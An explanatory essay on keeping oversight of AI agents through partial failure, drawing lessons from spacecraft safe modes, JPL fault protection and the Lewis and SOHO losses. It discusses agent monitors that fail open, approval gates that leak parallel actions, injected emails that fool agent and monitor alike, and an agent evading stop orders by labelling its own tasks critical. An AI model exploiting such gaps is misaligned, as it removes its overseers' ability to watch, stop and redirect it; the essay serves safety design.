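# Designing AI agents so that oversight survives partial failure: lessons from spacecraft and fly-by-wire aircraft

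## Partial failure and the order in which functions are lost

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Like any machine with several parts, an agent can suffer a partial failure, in which one part breaks while the rest keep running. Designers of spacecraft and fly-by-wire aircraft (aircraft in which computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces) expect partial failures and decide in advance which functions the vehicle will give up early and which it will keep to the end. A spacecraft in safe mode, for instance, switches off its instruments but keeps its power, heating and radio link to the ground.

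The same design question applies to agents: when one part breaks, what stops working first, and do people keep the oversight functions of seeing what the agent is doing (monitoring), stopping it (shutdown) and redirecting it (command)? The order of loss can matter more than the amount of damage. An agent that loses its tools but still reports to its owner is only an inconvenience, because it can't do its work. If it instead loses contact with its owner but keeps its tools, it can go on spending money or deleting files, and the quality of its work may not show that anything broke.

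### What an agent is made of

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is the trained network that reads text and proposes the next step. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which feeds it context, runs its tool calls and holds its credentials. Harnesses range from about 100 lines of code to around a million. In the smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, the safety subsystem consists only of caps on cost and the number of steps.

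Five more parts matter for oversight. The context window is the text the model can take in at once. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it the scarcest shared resource in any agent system, because the owner's instructions must share it with everything the tools return. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses the term "context manager" for the component that compacts the history when it grows too long. The tools act on the outside world, and the credentials (passwords and access tokens) give the tools access to accounts. A monitor is a program or a second model that checks what the agent does. The human channel is the screen, chat or phone through which reports go out and orders come in.

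*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the model proposes an action and the harness determines whether and how that action takes effect. A stop button that acts on the harness therefore doesn't need the model's cooperation, but a stop request typed into the conversation does.

Suppose a small company has an agent that pays its invoices and reports to the bookkeeper. The table gives one ordinary failure for each part.

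| Part | Everyday failure | Monitoring | Shutdown | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It reads 1,250 as 12,500 and overpays | Works: the log shows the payment | Works, if the button acts on the harness | Weakened: the model may misread the correction too |
| Context window | After 200 invoices the harness condenses the history, and "never pay Supplier X" drops out | The log works but shows nothing odd | The button works; a standing order to stop at a spending limit can drop out too | Lost for that order, without warning |
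| Harness | The cancel routine ends the run on screen but not the process sending a payment | Misleading: the screen shows "cancelled" | Lost for the payment under way | Lost for that payment: a refusal comes too late |
| Tool | The bank's interface takes a payment, then times out, and the agent pays again | Wrong: the log shows one error and one payment | Works | Works, but cannot bring the money back |
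| Credentials | The login for the company chat expires | Lost: no reports arrive | Works at the console, fails from the chat | Lost from the chat |
| Monitor | The checking program crashes overnight | Lost, apart from the raw log | The button works, but no alarm prompts anyone to press it | Works, but blind |
| Human channel | The bookkeeper's phone runs flat | The log grows and nobody reads it | Lost until the bookkeeper finds another device | Lost for the same time |

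In most of these rows, the agent can keep paying invoices at full speed after some part of oversight has failed. Even when nothing has broken, the human channel often carries little information. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced where model outputs go in 40 popular open-source agent systems and found that 48% steer the program or run as code, and that 73% of those never reach a person.

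Widely used products behave as the harness row describes. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The basic tests involved no language model, so any flaw they exposed was in the framework. Five of the six frameworks offer an approval gate, which pauses a run until a person approves an action. In all five, the gate paused only the branch of work that had requested approval. Actions in parallel branches of the same step went ahead, and a later "reject" could not undo them. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 of these parallel actions ran despite the pause, while none of the 363 actions downstream of the gate did. A tool on a separate worker thread could also finish its job after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

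It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Khan used live models, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked. In more natural episodes from the benchmark τ-bench, the models made their changes one at a time and did not trigger the flaw.

### The vocabulary of dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard terms. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service, and a fault is a cause of failure. For example, a reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns a spacecraft. A worn bearing in the wheel is a fault, and the wheel's resulting inability to turn the craft is a failure. If the craft can no longer point its telescope but can still communicate with the ground, it has suffered a partial failure and runs in a degraded mode. *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*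 (Hogan, 2009) uses the terms differently, calling a problem a fault if the system can recover the function and a failure if it cannot.

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) gives the example of a spacecraft that carries five identical reaction wheels and needs three. Such spares protect against random wear but not against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once. If the engineers sized the bearing wrongly for the launch, every wheel has the same weak bearing. Hogan's review attributes most space vehicle failures to common causes.

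The usual remedy is dissimilarity, which means building redundant parts from different hardware, software or specifications. For example, thrusters can turn the craft when the wheels cannot. But Hogan warns that separately written programs are not reliably independent if they start from a common specification, and recommends separate specifications for critical functions. The problem is worse for an agent whose monitor runs on the same underlying model, since a misleading email that fools the agent may well fool the monitor too.

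A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when something breaks, like a train whose brakes clamp on when they lose air pressure. A fail-operational system keeps doing its essential job after a failure because stopping is not safe. For example, an airliner flies on after losing an engine. A safe state is one in which a system can remain without causing harm while people work out what to do, as a car can when it is parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.

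Under NASA's definition, which makes the order of loss explicit, a fail-safe design preserves "some critical subset of functions", and the move into a safe state is a change of goals, "preserving some goals while jettisoning others". Someone has to specify which goals to preserve. For an agent, the question is whether these include monitoring, shutdown and command, and whether the parts that provide them can work without the parts that have failed.

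### When the monitor is the part that breaks

Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024), in *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, distinguish availability from integrity, two qualities that are conflated in everyday talk of reliability. Availability is the ability to provide a service at all, while integrity is the assurance that its output is either correct or recognisably incorrect. Raising one often lowers the other. Their example is the self-checking pair, two computers that do the same calculation and send a result only if they agree.

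Suppose, for illustration, that each computer has a 1% chance of going wrong on a given flight, independently of the other. The pair then falls silent on about 2% of flights, because a fault in either one silences it. It sends a wrong command only if both computers go wrong in the same way, which happens on at most one flight in 10,000. The pair therefore has higher integrity but lower availability than a single computer. The one-in-10,000 limit would not hold if a common-cause fault led both computers to make the same mistake.

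A monitor can crash and give no verdict, or it can keep running and give a wrong one, either a false alarm or silence when something has gone wrong. A crash is easier to notice. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a prototype that puts a checking model between agents and their tools. If the checking model is unavailable, the system denies every tool call until it recovers. That guarantee does not cover a model that returns a well-formed but wrong probability, so the design also relies on a calibration check at startup and a further layer of rules. Wrong verdicts can be common. In tests of a framework for supervising robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 38.7% of violations overall and detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person was too close.

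When a monitor does not respond, an agent can either continue unmonitored (failing open) or halt (failing closed). A default setting often determines which happens. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a product in which agents must ask a policy server before each tool call. If the server does not respond, the agent's software refuses the call when the role is set to fail closed and lets it run when the role is set to fail open. The documentation recommends failing closed wherever the policy is meant to block actions, but the product fails open by default. Some monitoring survives when a role fails open, because the software writes a gap marker to disk before the call runs, so people can later find out which actions nobody checked.

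Weng and colleagues found a starker case in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An optional safety check uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The code allows the call if the model's reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request fails. In all, five of the six return paths allow it. Two later guards would fail closed if the check reported an error, but the check returns an ordinary "allow" instead. Hodson and colleagues make the general point about avionics that failure-tolerant components do not by themselves make a system failure-tolerant.

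Fail-open handling appeared in 30 of the 40 systems, at 146 places, but Weng and colleagues could trace little security damage to it. They judged 23 of the 146 gaps technically exploitable, and the missing check would have even partly blocked the attack in only one. The gaps matter more because they remove a layer of oversight than because they let attackers in.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* makes failing closed the default but acknowledges that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical operations. Whether a system can halt safely depends on where it is and what it is doing.

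### Why a satellite can wait and an airliner cannot

Hogan describes a fail-safe satellite that sheds electrical loads, lets gravity pull it into an attitude that keeps its batteries charged, and waits for ground controllers. That wait can be long. A solar panel on the Alexis satellite broke loose during launch, damaged the magnetometer and left the craft tumbling. Light reflected from the Earth slowly charged the batteries enough for controllers to regain control six weeks later. They worked out which way the craft was pointing by commanding its magnetic coils from the ground, and began operations three months after launch.

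If the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces halt at cruising height, the aircraft keeps moving with nobody steering it, and the nearest runway where it could safely stop may be an hour away. Designers therefore make the aircraft fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, and its control laws (the rules by which a flight computer turns pilot input into movement of the control surfaces) step down in stages.

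This contrast depends on what Hodson and colleagues call time to effect, the time between a failure and its consequences. If it is long enough, people can detect the problem and intervene; otherwise the machine has to cope alone. Time to effect can change for the same vehicle depending on what it is doing. A spacecraft that can drift safely for weeks may have under a minute before a collision if its attitude control malfunctions while docking. According to the NASA handbook, events such as orbit insertion usually call for a fail-operational response.

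According to the handbook, detecting, diagnosing and responding to a failure must take less time in total than the failure takes to cause irreversible harm. That total includes the time taken by any people involved. If an agent makes a payment every ten seconds and a bookkeeper takes twenty minutes to notice an alert, the agent will make 120 payments before the bookkeeper can stop it, even if the shutdown function works.

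Most agents, like the satellite, can stop safely most of the time. Halting an agent that is drafting a report delays the report slightly, but halting one halfway through moving a customer database can leave records in neither place. An agent's safe state depends on the step it has reached, so a rule that halts it whenever the monitor fails will sometimes halt it at an unsafe step.

Any partial failure can be examined by asking what the system lost first, what it lost last or kept, and whether its designers intended that order. Intent matters because a good order that came from luck may not recur. Alexis lost its pointing early and kept enough power for controllers to recover it. Engineers can plan for ground control as a backup, but Hogan credits good fortune for the charge that made it usable. In the Gemini CLI check, a failed request first removes the power to refuse, while the agent keeps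 its tools. The code sets that order in advance, whether or not anyone considered it.

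## Spacecraft safe mode: keeping the command link when the rest is switched off

A satellite can usually wait for help, but it has to survive until help arrives. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a valve on Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn. If the valve had failed to close after topping up the pressure in the tanks, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first warning reached Earth, because radio signals from Saturn take more than an hour to arrive. The spacecraft's software therefore has to respond first. It stops the mission's current work, protects the hardware, opens a radio link and leaves the diagnosis to people. Engineers call this response safing and the resulting state safe mode.

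NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Cassini and the two Voyager probes, has published its rules for safing in unusual detail.

### A safing response, step by step

Cassini ran on three generators that turned heat from radioactive material into electricity. If one shorted out, the response would go roughly as follows.

1. A monitor in the power system finds that the power supply has dropped below a preset threshold. It waits until the reading has stayed low for a set time, so that a brief glitch doesn't set off a response.
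2. The power system isolates all three generators, switches off every non-essential load, steadies the voltage and turns the essential equipment back on. It also sets flags to record what happened.
3. The main computer restarts, finds the flags, reconnects the two healthy generators and starts the general safe-mode response.
4. That response cancels the stored sequence, which is the list of timed commands that the craft was following, and turns off the instruments.
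5. The craft turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe. A solar-powered craft must also end up power-positive, with its panels producing more electricity than it uses.
6. The radio switches to a low-gain antenna and to low data rates in both directions. This antenna has a broad beam, so it works even if the craft is pointing badly, and a slow signal is easier to pick out of the noise. The craft then waits for the ground.

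The power system has to act before the main computer does. As Morgan points out, a craft-wide loss of power would shut down the computer too, so the safe-mode response would never run. The fallback therefore depends on a simpler layer that can work without the computer.

Monitors sometimes trip when nothing is wrong. In June 2009 the computer on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted unexpectedly, and the craft went into safe mode while staying in contact with Earth. According to SatNews' *Mars Orbiter Gets The ReBoot* (2009), engineers had concluded that a cosmic ray or solar particle probably caused a similar reboot that February by hitting the electronics and producing a false voltage reading. The eleventh revision of JPL's design principles (JPL, 2025) treats false alarms as inevitable and says that a craft should tolerate them throughout its mission. Entering safe mode unnecessarily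 loses some days of science, which designers can accept. Where a false alarm would do more harm, for instance by cutting off the downlink, JPL's older rules require two independent detections before the response starts.

### Hardware first, then uplink, then downlink

Those older rules are in JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), which lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as missions that used the practice. Under these rules, a safing response should provide, in order of priority, a safe state for the hardware, an uplink (the radio path from Earth to the craft) and a downlink (the path back). Hardware comes first because a frozen or overheated radio can't receive anything. *Fault Protection* also requires the craft to provide an uplink in the long term, so protecting the hardware can justify a delay in restoring command but not its permanent loss.

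The uplink carries the oversight functions of command and shutdown, and the downlink carries monitoring. JPL would rather lose the downlink than the uplink, because controllers can use a working uplink to repair the downlink, but if the receiver fails, they can only monitor the craft. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) describes how, in 1998, a faulty decoder on Voyager 2 issued a power command that nobody had sent. The command switched off the exciter, a part that the transmitter needs, and the craft stopped transmitting for two and a half days. It could still receive, so controllers were able to turn the exciter back on with a command from the ground.

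JPL's 2025 principles therefore require a way to send commands without receiving any signal back ("commanding in the blind") for emergencies such as an antenna pointing away from Earth. They also require a craft in safe mode to transmit at least a carrier, a plain radio tone with no data on it. The tone can be intermittent as long as ground controllers can predict when to listen for it.

Voyager 1 came close to that minimum in October 2024. According to Behind the Black's *Engineers reactivate thrusters on Voyager-1 that have been out of commission*, the probe had already switched off every non-essential system except its science instruments when its fault protection detected another power shortage. The software switched from the main transmitter to a weaker one that used less power and had been idle since 1981. Engineers took some time to find the faint signal but recovered the mission.

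Ranking command above monitoring works for a spacecraft in safe mode partly because the craft has cancelled its sequence and turned off its instruments, so it is doing nothing that people would urgently need to see. An AI agent that loses its reporting may still be able to use its tools, and the same ranking would suit it less well.

### Two weeks of waiting, and no restart without people

Under the 1995 practice, a craft should typically be able to hold its safe state for two weeks. Engineers put an automatic response on board only if the ground can't practically respond or if the fault needs action within two weeks. The ground handles everything else, including all diagnosis. The 2025 principles keep 14 days as the typical figure but let each project set its own according to how often it plans to contact the craft, so that one missed contact does not become an emergency.

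If a fault response stops an ordinary stored command sequence, the software must not resume it, presumably because the sequence may have caused the fault. Even if it didn't, its later commands assume the spacecraft is in a condition that no longer holds. JPL similarly says its operators should send no commands until they understand the event, because "more harm than good could result".

Voyager engineers have checked the spacecraft after a fault before resuming normal operations. After an onboard shutdown on Voyager 2 in January 2020, they turned off one of its high-power systems and turned its instruments back on. JPL's *Voyager 2 returns to normal operations* reports that on 28 January the instruments had not yet resumed taking data and engineers were reviewing the rest of the spacecraft. When Voyager 1 changed transmitters in 2024, the team left the main transmitter off until it could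 find out what had triggered the fault protection, according to ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home*.

Operators also need to know that their decisions will stay in effect. The 2025 principles say that operators should be able to disable an automatic response in a way that the craft can't reverse by itself. Otherwise a later event on board could undo the setting without their noticing.

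Waiting for the ground becomes less practical as a spacecraft gets farther from Earth. An old Voyager routine responded to certain computer errors by putting the craft in a quiet state until people intervened. Matsumoto calls this ideal for the original mission but impractical for the present one, with its day-long signal times and a staff of about 12. In 1995 the team wrote a patch that restarts some of the critical functions automatically. Voyager 1 first needed it in 2014, and it worked. Designers therefore have to decide, separately from the rule against resuming cancelled work, which basic functions the craft may restart on its own so that it can keep waiting.

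People can diagnose a fault only if the evidence survives, so the 1995 practice requires the craft to record engineering data before, during and after any fault response, and forbids the response from overwriting diagnostic data. Operators must be able to reconstruct the audit trail (the order in which the protections acted), so the craft keeps the identity and time of every active monitor and response and, preferably, the reading that triggered each response. The live telemetry must also show which protections are enabled and what the disabled monitors would have reported. A further goal is to send "high water marks", which show how close each monitor has come to tripping.

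These records are no use if they depend on the broken part. JPL cites its SMAP satellite, where a power converter failed. The converter's voltage reading was unavailable whenever the voltage was missing, which hampered the diagnosis. An agent whose harness writes the only log has the same weakness, because the log stops when the harness does.

### A fallback that does not need the broken part

Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) says that every NASA spacecraft it covers should have a power-positive, thermally safe control mode for emergencies, called Safe Hold (Rule 1.17). Under the rule, the fault that triggered Safe Hold should not compromise the mode's safety, and the mode should use the minimum hardware needed to hold a safe attitude. The rules are guidance, so a project may depart from them if it explains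 the added risk.

The second condition supports the first, because every extra sensor or motor that Safe Hold relies on is one more part that may already have failed. Goddard Space Flight Center adds that complexity makes the controller's behaviour harder to predict, just when people most need to predict it.

The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter carried several identical copies of its file system, according to NASA's *Initialization*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook. After launch, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt them all during aerobraking, when the craft dips into the Martian atmosphere to change its orbit. The copies were open to this common-cause failure because they were identical. If the craft had needed those files to enter safe mode or reboot, NASA could have lost the mission. The Spirit rover had a related problem in 2004, when a shutdown command needed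 the part that had broken.

Restarting is a common remedy for software trouble, but it only works if it clears the bad data that caused the trouble. The handbook therefore calls for software that counts failed restarts and relies on less saved information each time. The first attempt might keep the stored clock, attitude and file tables. Later attempts discard more of these, down to a minimal boot that needs only enough equipment to keep the craft safe and let the ground take over. According to JPL, some missions carried a separate version of the flight software that could run without the file system. An agent could similarly reuse less of its conversation history and stored notes after each failed restart, since a fresh process that reloads a corrupted history will repeat the error.

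To protect the command link, Goddard Space Flight Center's rule 1.40 states that designers should prevent the loss of command authority. The notes to the rule advise against making it possible to turn off the command receiver. With its receiver off, a spacecraft can't receive a radio command to turn it back on. The notes also warn against making it possible to power the spacecraft down completely. If a spacecraft can enter a temporary state in which it can't receive commands, it should be able to leave that state by itself.

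The ban on a full power-down does not carry over to AI agents, because shutdown is one of the functions people want to preserve. Nobody can walk up to a satellite and turn it on again, but an agent's owner can restart it from the same console that stopped it. A narrower part of rule 1.40 does carry over: no action, by the operator or the machine, should remove the channel through which the next command would arrive. An agent with permission to edit its own configuration, or to revoke its owner's login, could break that rule by accident.

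### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft cannot directly detect that its receiver has failed, because it also receives nothing when nobody on Earth is transmitting. JPL's solution is the command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a command. If the countdown reaches zero, the software responds as if a fault on board were blocking the commands, and starts trying alternatives.

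Morgan describes Cassini's version, in which the countdown usually lasted several days. At zero, the craft ran the safe-mode response, pointed its high-gain antenna at the Sun and put its radio in a known configuration. Seen from Saturn, the Earth is always close to the Sun, so the Sun's direction is a good guess when the craft may have lost track of where the Earth is. The craft then waited 15 hours for a command from the ground. If none came, it began swapping radio units for their backups, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes so that the ground could try the new arrangement. After working through the radio units, it switched to its second main computer and began the cycle again.

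Any command that got through stopped the cycle and left the craft in the configuration that had worked. The command-loss response repeats until a command arrives, whereas JPL's other fault responses disable themselves after their final step so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever.

Matsumoto reports that the timer on the Voyagers runs for six weeks. The flight team tries to reset it every week, often without a return signal to confirm that the command arrived, so several attempts in a row can fail before the craft reacts. That margin matters because each swap the craft makes in response may replace a working unit with a faulty one. A short timer would often trigger needless swaps, while a long one would leave a craft that cannot receive commands waiting for weeks.

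The timer also depends on the craft having working spare hardware. Voyager 2 lost one of its two receivers in 1978. In the same year a capacitor failed in the other, which now picks up only a very narrow band of frequencies that shifts with the craft's temperature. The command-loss routine can still try other hardware, but it has no second receiver to try. JPL therefore added a program called the Backup Mission Load, which would continue a reduced version of the yearly routine of observations and transmissions if the craft permanently lost the ability to receive commands. By 2016 neither Voyager had activated it.

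A probe in deep space can reasonably carry on without contact, because measuring magnetic fields harms nobody. An agent that pays invoices could use the same kind of timer, but when the timer runs out, the agent should stop paying and try other ways of reaching its owner. The useful part of JPL's design is that it treats a long silence as evidence of a broken channel, whereas a program that simply waits for objections would treat it as consent.

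### Faults outside the design, and events that outrank safety

JPL's 1995 practice for fault protection assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that the next will not come until the craft has finished responding to the first. Morgan explains that if several alarms go off during a response, the software treats them all as symptoms of the original fault. Under the 2025 principles, a craft should also survive several faults if they occur at different times and in parts that work independently. JPL still excludes simultaneous faults because it considers them unlikely.

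That judgement is sound for worn bearings and stray cosmic rays, but not for an attacker, who can deliberately cause two faults at once. The 1995 practice does not require protection against sabotage or operator errors, and usually does not require it against errors in the craft's design, because omitting this protection simplifies development. Designers may add it if practical.

In July 2023, operators lost contact with Voyager 2 after their planned commands mistakenly turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the craft was due to reposition itself in October as a matter of routine, which would have limited the outage to about three months without any intervention. Before then, a station in Australia sent what NASA called an interstellar "shout" across more than 12.3 billion miles, commanding the craft to turn back, and contact resumed 37 hours later.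 Neither the routine turn nor the strong signal depended on anyone having foreseen this particular mistake.

JPL's current principles also require a craft to protect itself against all incorrect commands, and against correct ones that arrive at the wrong time and would put at risk its ability to receive and act on further commands. Irreversible actions need two independent commands. Without that rule, one stray command could start a Mars lander's descent routine while the lander was still travelling between planets.

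The failures that owners of AI agents worry about most are largely the ones that these exclusions left out of JPL's requirements for fault protection. A misleading email written to take over an agent is sabotage, and a model that misreads an invoice while its hardware is working properly is closer to a design error than to a broken part.

JPL also makes an exception to safing for critical events, such as the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit, when completing the event takes priority over the safety of the craft. A probe that shut down its engine and waited for instructions would fly past the planet and have no second chance to enter orbit. If a fault interrupts a critical sequence, the software deals with the fault and then resumes the sequence without human approval, whereas an ordinary sequence stays cancelled. Designers may also switch off some protections during the event so that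 a false alarm can't disrupt it.

Even then, Goddard Space Flight Center asks for live telemetry and command during critical operations where possible, and otherwise for a stored record detailed enough to show how the event went. The exception is tolerable because engineers decide in advance which sequences are critical, and because an engine burn soon ends. A similar exception might be justified for a few minutes while an agent is halfway through moving a customer database. But if the agent could label its own tasks critical, it could evade any stop order.

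### Cyber-safe mode

Ordinary safe mode is designed for accidental faults, such as memory scrambled by radiation, and it depends on the takeover software being as the engineers installed it. An intruder who has altered the spacecraft's software could also have altered safe mode, or could trigger it on purpose because the spacecraft's defences are weaker in that state.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state*, part of the company's catalogue of spacecraft attacks and countermeasures, sets requirements for a "cyber-safe mode". As in ordinary safe mode, the craft shuts down its non-essential functions. It then verifies that a "gold" image, a reference copy of the software and settings, came from an approved supplier and has not been changed, and restarts from it. Hardware controls on the memory prevent the normal flight software and ordinary commands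 from modifying the image. Any updates to it must go through a separately authorised process that always leaves a trusted version to return to.

Cyber-safe mode goes a step further than NASA's restart rules. Under those rules, a spacecraft reboots with less and less saved data because its recent memory may be unreliable, but it still runs its stored program. Cyber-safe mode is designed for cases where the installed program may be unreliable too, so it uses only a copy that the program could never write to.

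Authentication and encryption also stay on, so the craft accepts only authorised commands even in an emergency. This protects the command link from intruders, but it also means the rightful operators lose the link if the unit that checks commands breaks or the ground loses its keys. The Aerospace Corporation favours integrity over availability here, and asks that the security functions keep working through power dips, when a careless design might bypass them.

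The automatic defences must also be compatible with the older fault protection, since two systems that can both reconfigure a craft may work against each other. For example, a countermeasure that isolates a suspicious radio could cut the link that a safing response is trying to open. Under the catalogue's rules, the craft must not carry out such incompatible measures by itself, and the safety of the vehicle and its continued operation come first.

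For an agent, the equivalent would be a harness that restarts from a signed copy in storage that the agent can't write to, with an empty context window and fresh credentials. This would remove a malicious instruction from the agent's notes, but the model would still have the same trained tendencies and could act on the same email again. The signature shows who approved the copy and that it is intact, but not that it works. NASA lost its Lewis satellite, for example, because of a flaw in a safe mode that the satellite's own builders had installed.

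## Lewis and SOHO: emergency modes that failed

Lewis, a small Earth-imaging satellite that TRW built for NASA, reached orbit on 23 August 1997 and stopped communicating three days later. In June 1998, operators lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory that NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) ran jointly. Each craft had an emergency mode that was supposed to keep its solar panels facing the Sun until people could help. Lewis's mode had a design flaw that no test had exposed. SOHO's had worked before, but its operators had unknowingly disabled a part it needed.

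### The rotation that Lewis could not sense

NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) traces the loss to how the safe mode held the craft. A solid object can spin stably about the axis with its largest or smallest moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned), but not about the intermediate one. For example, a closed book turns cleanly when spun flat like a frisbee but twists in mid-air when flipped top over bottom. When an object spins about its intermediate axis, any small wobble grows exponentially, and it grows faster at higher spin rates.

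Lewis's safe mode pointed the intermediate axis at the Sun and relied on thrusters to keep it there. The failure went as follows.

1. A slight imbalance between the thrusters started the craft turning about the axis that pointed at the Sun. Safe mode used a single gyro (a rotation sensor), which measured only the other two axes, so the control system did not detect the turn.
2. Because this spin was unstable, some of it spread into an axis that the gyro did measure. The thrusters fired more and more to cancel it.
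3. A cut-off disabled the thrusters, as it did whenever they fired for more than 225 milliseconds in about a minute. Control passed to the backup processor, but its thrusters also fired too much and the cut-off disabled them too.
4. The craft drifted freely, turned by up to 90 degrees and settled into a flat spin of about two revolutions per minute. Its solar panels were now nearly edge-on to the Sun, and the battery drained.

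TRW had added the cut-off to save fuel and to stop the thrusters from accidentally spinning up the craft. But on Lewis, it removed the only thing holding the craft in a safe attitude. The cut-off would have been a sensible precaution on a craft that kept its attitude without active control.

A commercial spacecraft with a very similar control system avoided the problem. Its engineers had analysed thruster imbalance, found the instability and used several gyros in safe mode. Lewis's designers rejected that option partly because they believed one failed gyro would compromise a mode that used several. NASA's current rule that a fallback should use the minimum hardware rests on similar reasoning, but one two-axis gyro was less than the minimum for the attitude Lewis's designers had chosen.

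TRW had tested the safe mode, but under conditions that hid the flaw. Its engineers adapted a simulation from an earlier satellite, TOMS, which pointed a stable axis at the Sun and measured rotation about all three axes. The adapted version left out thruster imbalance and any initial spin. It also assumed Lewis was in its final orbit, 523 km up, where drag is lower than in the temporary 300 km orbit Lewis actually occupied. The simulated craft stayed stable for about twice the required 72 hours. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes and also left out the imbalance. After the loss, a simulation that included the imbalance closely reproduced the spin.

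### Why nobody was watching Lewis

The specification required safe mode to protect the craft for at least 72 hours without help, and TRW relied on that when it planned its staffing. To save money, TRW used a single crew, even for the first days in orbit. NASA's managers did not learn of this until after the loss. The ground stations also had a seven-hour gap in coverage each day, when the plan had allowed for less than three, because of radio interference with a classified programme.

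One of several warnings was that Lewis had already switched to its backup processor, for unknown reasons, by the first contact after launch. Every automatic switch-over also zeroed the table that controlled the transmitter, so the craft sent no live telemetry until the ground reloaded the table. This design removed monitoring when a fault had made it most useful. The investigators describe this effect only for the switch-over at launch and do not say whether the one during the final spin stopped telemetry again. Data on the onboard recorder might have explained the first switch-over, but the ground crew could not play it back.

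On 25 August, the crew returned Lewis to its main processor and then could not contact it for two orbits. When they regained contact, the craft was pointing about 28 degrees away from the Sun and had used 43% of its battery capacity. The crew put it into safe mode, saw it hold steady for four hours and went to rest without knowing what had gone wrong. The board's report gives their absence as about nine hours in one passage and 12 in others.

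The flat spin began after ground coverage had resumed but before the crew returned. By the time they discovered it, the battery was about 72% discharged, and by the next contact, 82%. Each contact lasted only about five minutes. The crew hurriedly made a plan, re-enabled the backup thrusters and commanded three one-second pulses to slow the spin. Lewis carried out only the first, because the crew had addressed the other two incorrectly. They never regained contact, and the satellite fell back into the atmosphere a month later.

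The board concluded that the flawed safe mode caused the loss, and that relying on it without adequate monitoring made the error fatal. It wrote, under the heading "A False Sense of Security", that confidence in the mode also led managers to neglect reviews, training and contingency planning. Reviews might have exposed the flaw, and training might have prepared the crew for those five minutes. Nobody had tested the 72-hour guarantee in the conditions that Lewis faced, although it made a 12-hour absence look safe.

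A company could make the same mistake with an agent that pays invoices. If the harness is supposed to halt the agent whenever the monitor crashes, the bookkeeper may feel safe leaving the agent running overnight. That is reasonable only if someone has deliberately crashed the monitor during a realistic batch of payments and seen the agent halt.

### SOHO and the gyro that stayed off

SOHO's emergency mode ran on hard-wired electronics instead of the craft's main attitude computer. These electronics fired the thrusters to keep the craft facing the Sun, using Sun sensors and one gyro. SOHO had three gyros for measuring roll, or rotation about the axis that points at the Sun. Gyro A served the emergency mode, gyro B triggered an alarm if the craft rolled too fast, and gyro C served the attitude computer.

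Gyros wear out, and SOHO seldom needed them, so the operators stopped gyro A when it was not in use. Onboard software was supposed to restart the gyro if the craft entered emergency mode, which meant that the hard-wired mode depended on a software setting.

NASA/ESA (1998) found that the operators' own command scripts had left that setting off. In February 1997 the operations team added an option to stop gyro A to a script called A_CONFIG_N. The script they normally used to stop the gyro also re-enabled the automatic restart, but the new option did not, because the person who wrote it lacked knowledge of the system. An engineer from SOHO's builder, Matra Marconi Space, had told the team to re-enable the restart every time they stopped the gyro. The script kept its old name, and nobody outside the team knew it had changed. The team first used the option on 24 June 1998, when a compressed schedule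 called for it even though gyro A could have stayed on.

A second script error that day left gyro B indicating 20 times the true roll rate. This false reading put SOHO into emergency mode at 23:16 Universal Time. The operators corrected gyro B's setting but did not notice that gyro A was still off.

To begin the recovery, they handed control to the attitude computer, which now used gyro A. The computer corrected the gyro's readings for a small known drift. Because the gyro had stopped, the correction alone looked like a slow roll. The computer fired thrusters to cancel this apparent roll, which set the spacecraft rolling. Gyro B detected the motion, and at 02:35 SOHO went into emergency mode again.

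Gyro A now showed no rotation while gyro B showed some. The operators concluded that gyro B was faulty and switched it off, although its reading was correct. A stopped gyro gives the same zero reading as a working gyro on a spacecraft that isn't rolling. Gyro A therefore lacked integrity, because nothing in its output showed that it was wrong.

When the computer took control again, it spun the craft up as before, but gyro B was no longer available to trigger an alarm. The emergency mode started for a third time at 04:38, only after the craft had tipped more than five degrees away from the Sun. Vandenbussche estimates in *SOHO's Recovery* that SOHO was by then spinning at about seven degrees per second, far faster than the mode's controller could handle. Telemetry stopped five minutes later.

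The operators could have prevented the loss at any point in those five hours by checking whether gyro A was spinning. Their instructions required this check, and SOHO had saved its last three frames of telemetry before each emergency for this purpose. The team did not look at the frames in the new control centre, which could display them conveniently, and after the first emergency they moved back to the old centre, which could not. Someone had reported that deficiency in 1994. Standard procedure also required a formal review before anyone declared that a key component had failed, but nobody held one.

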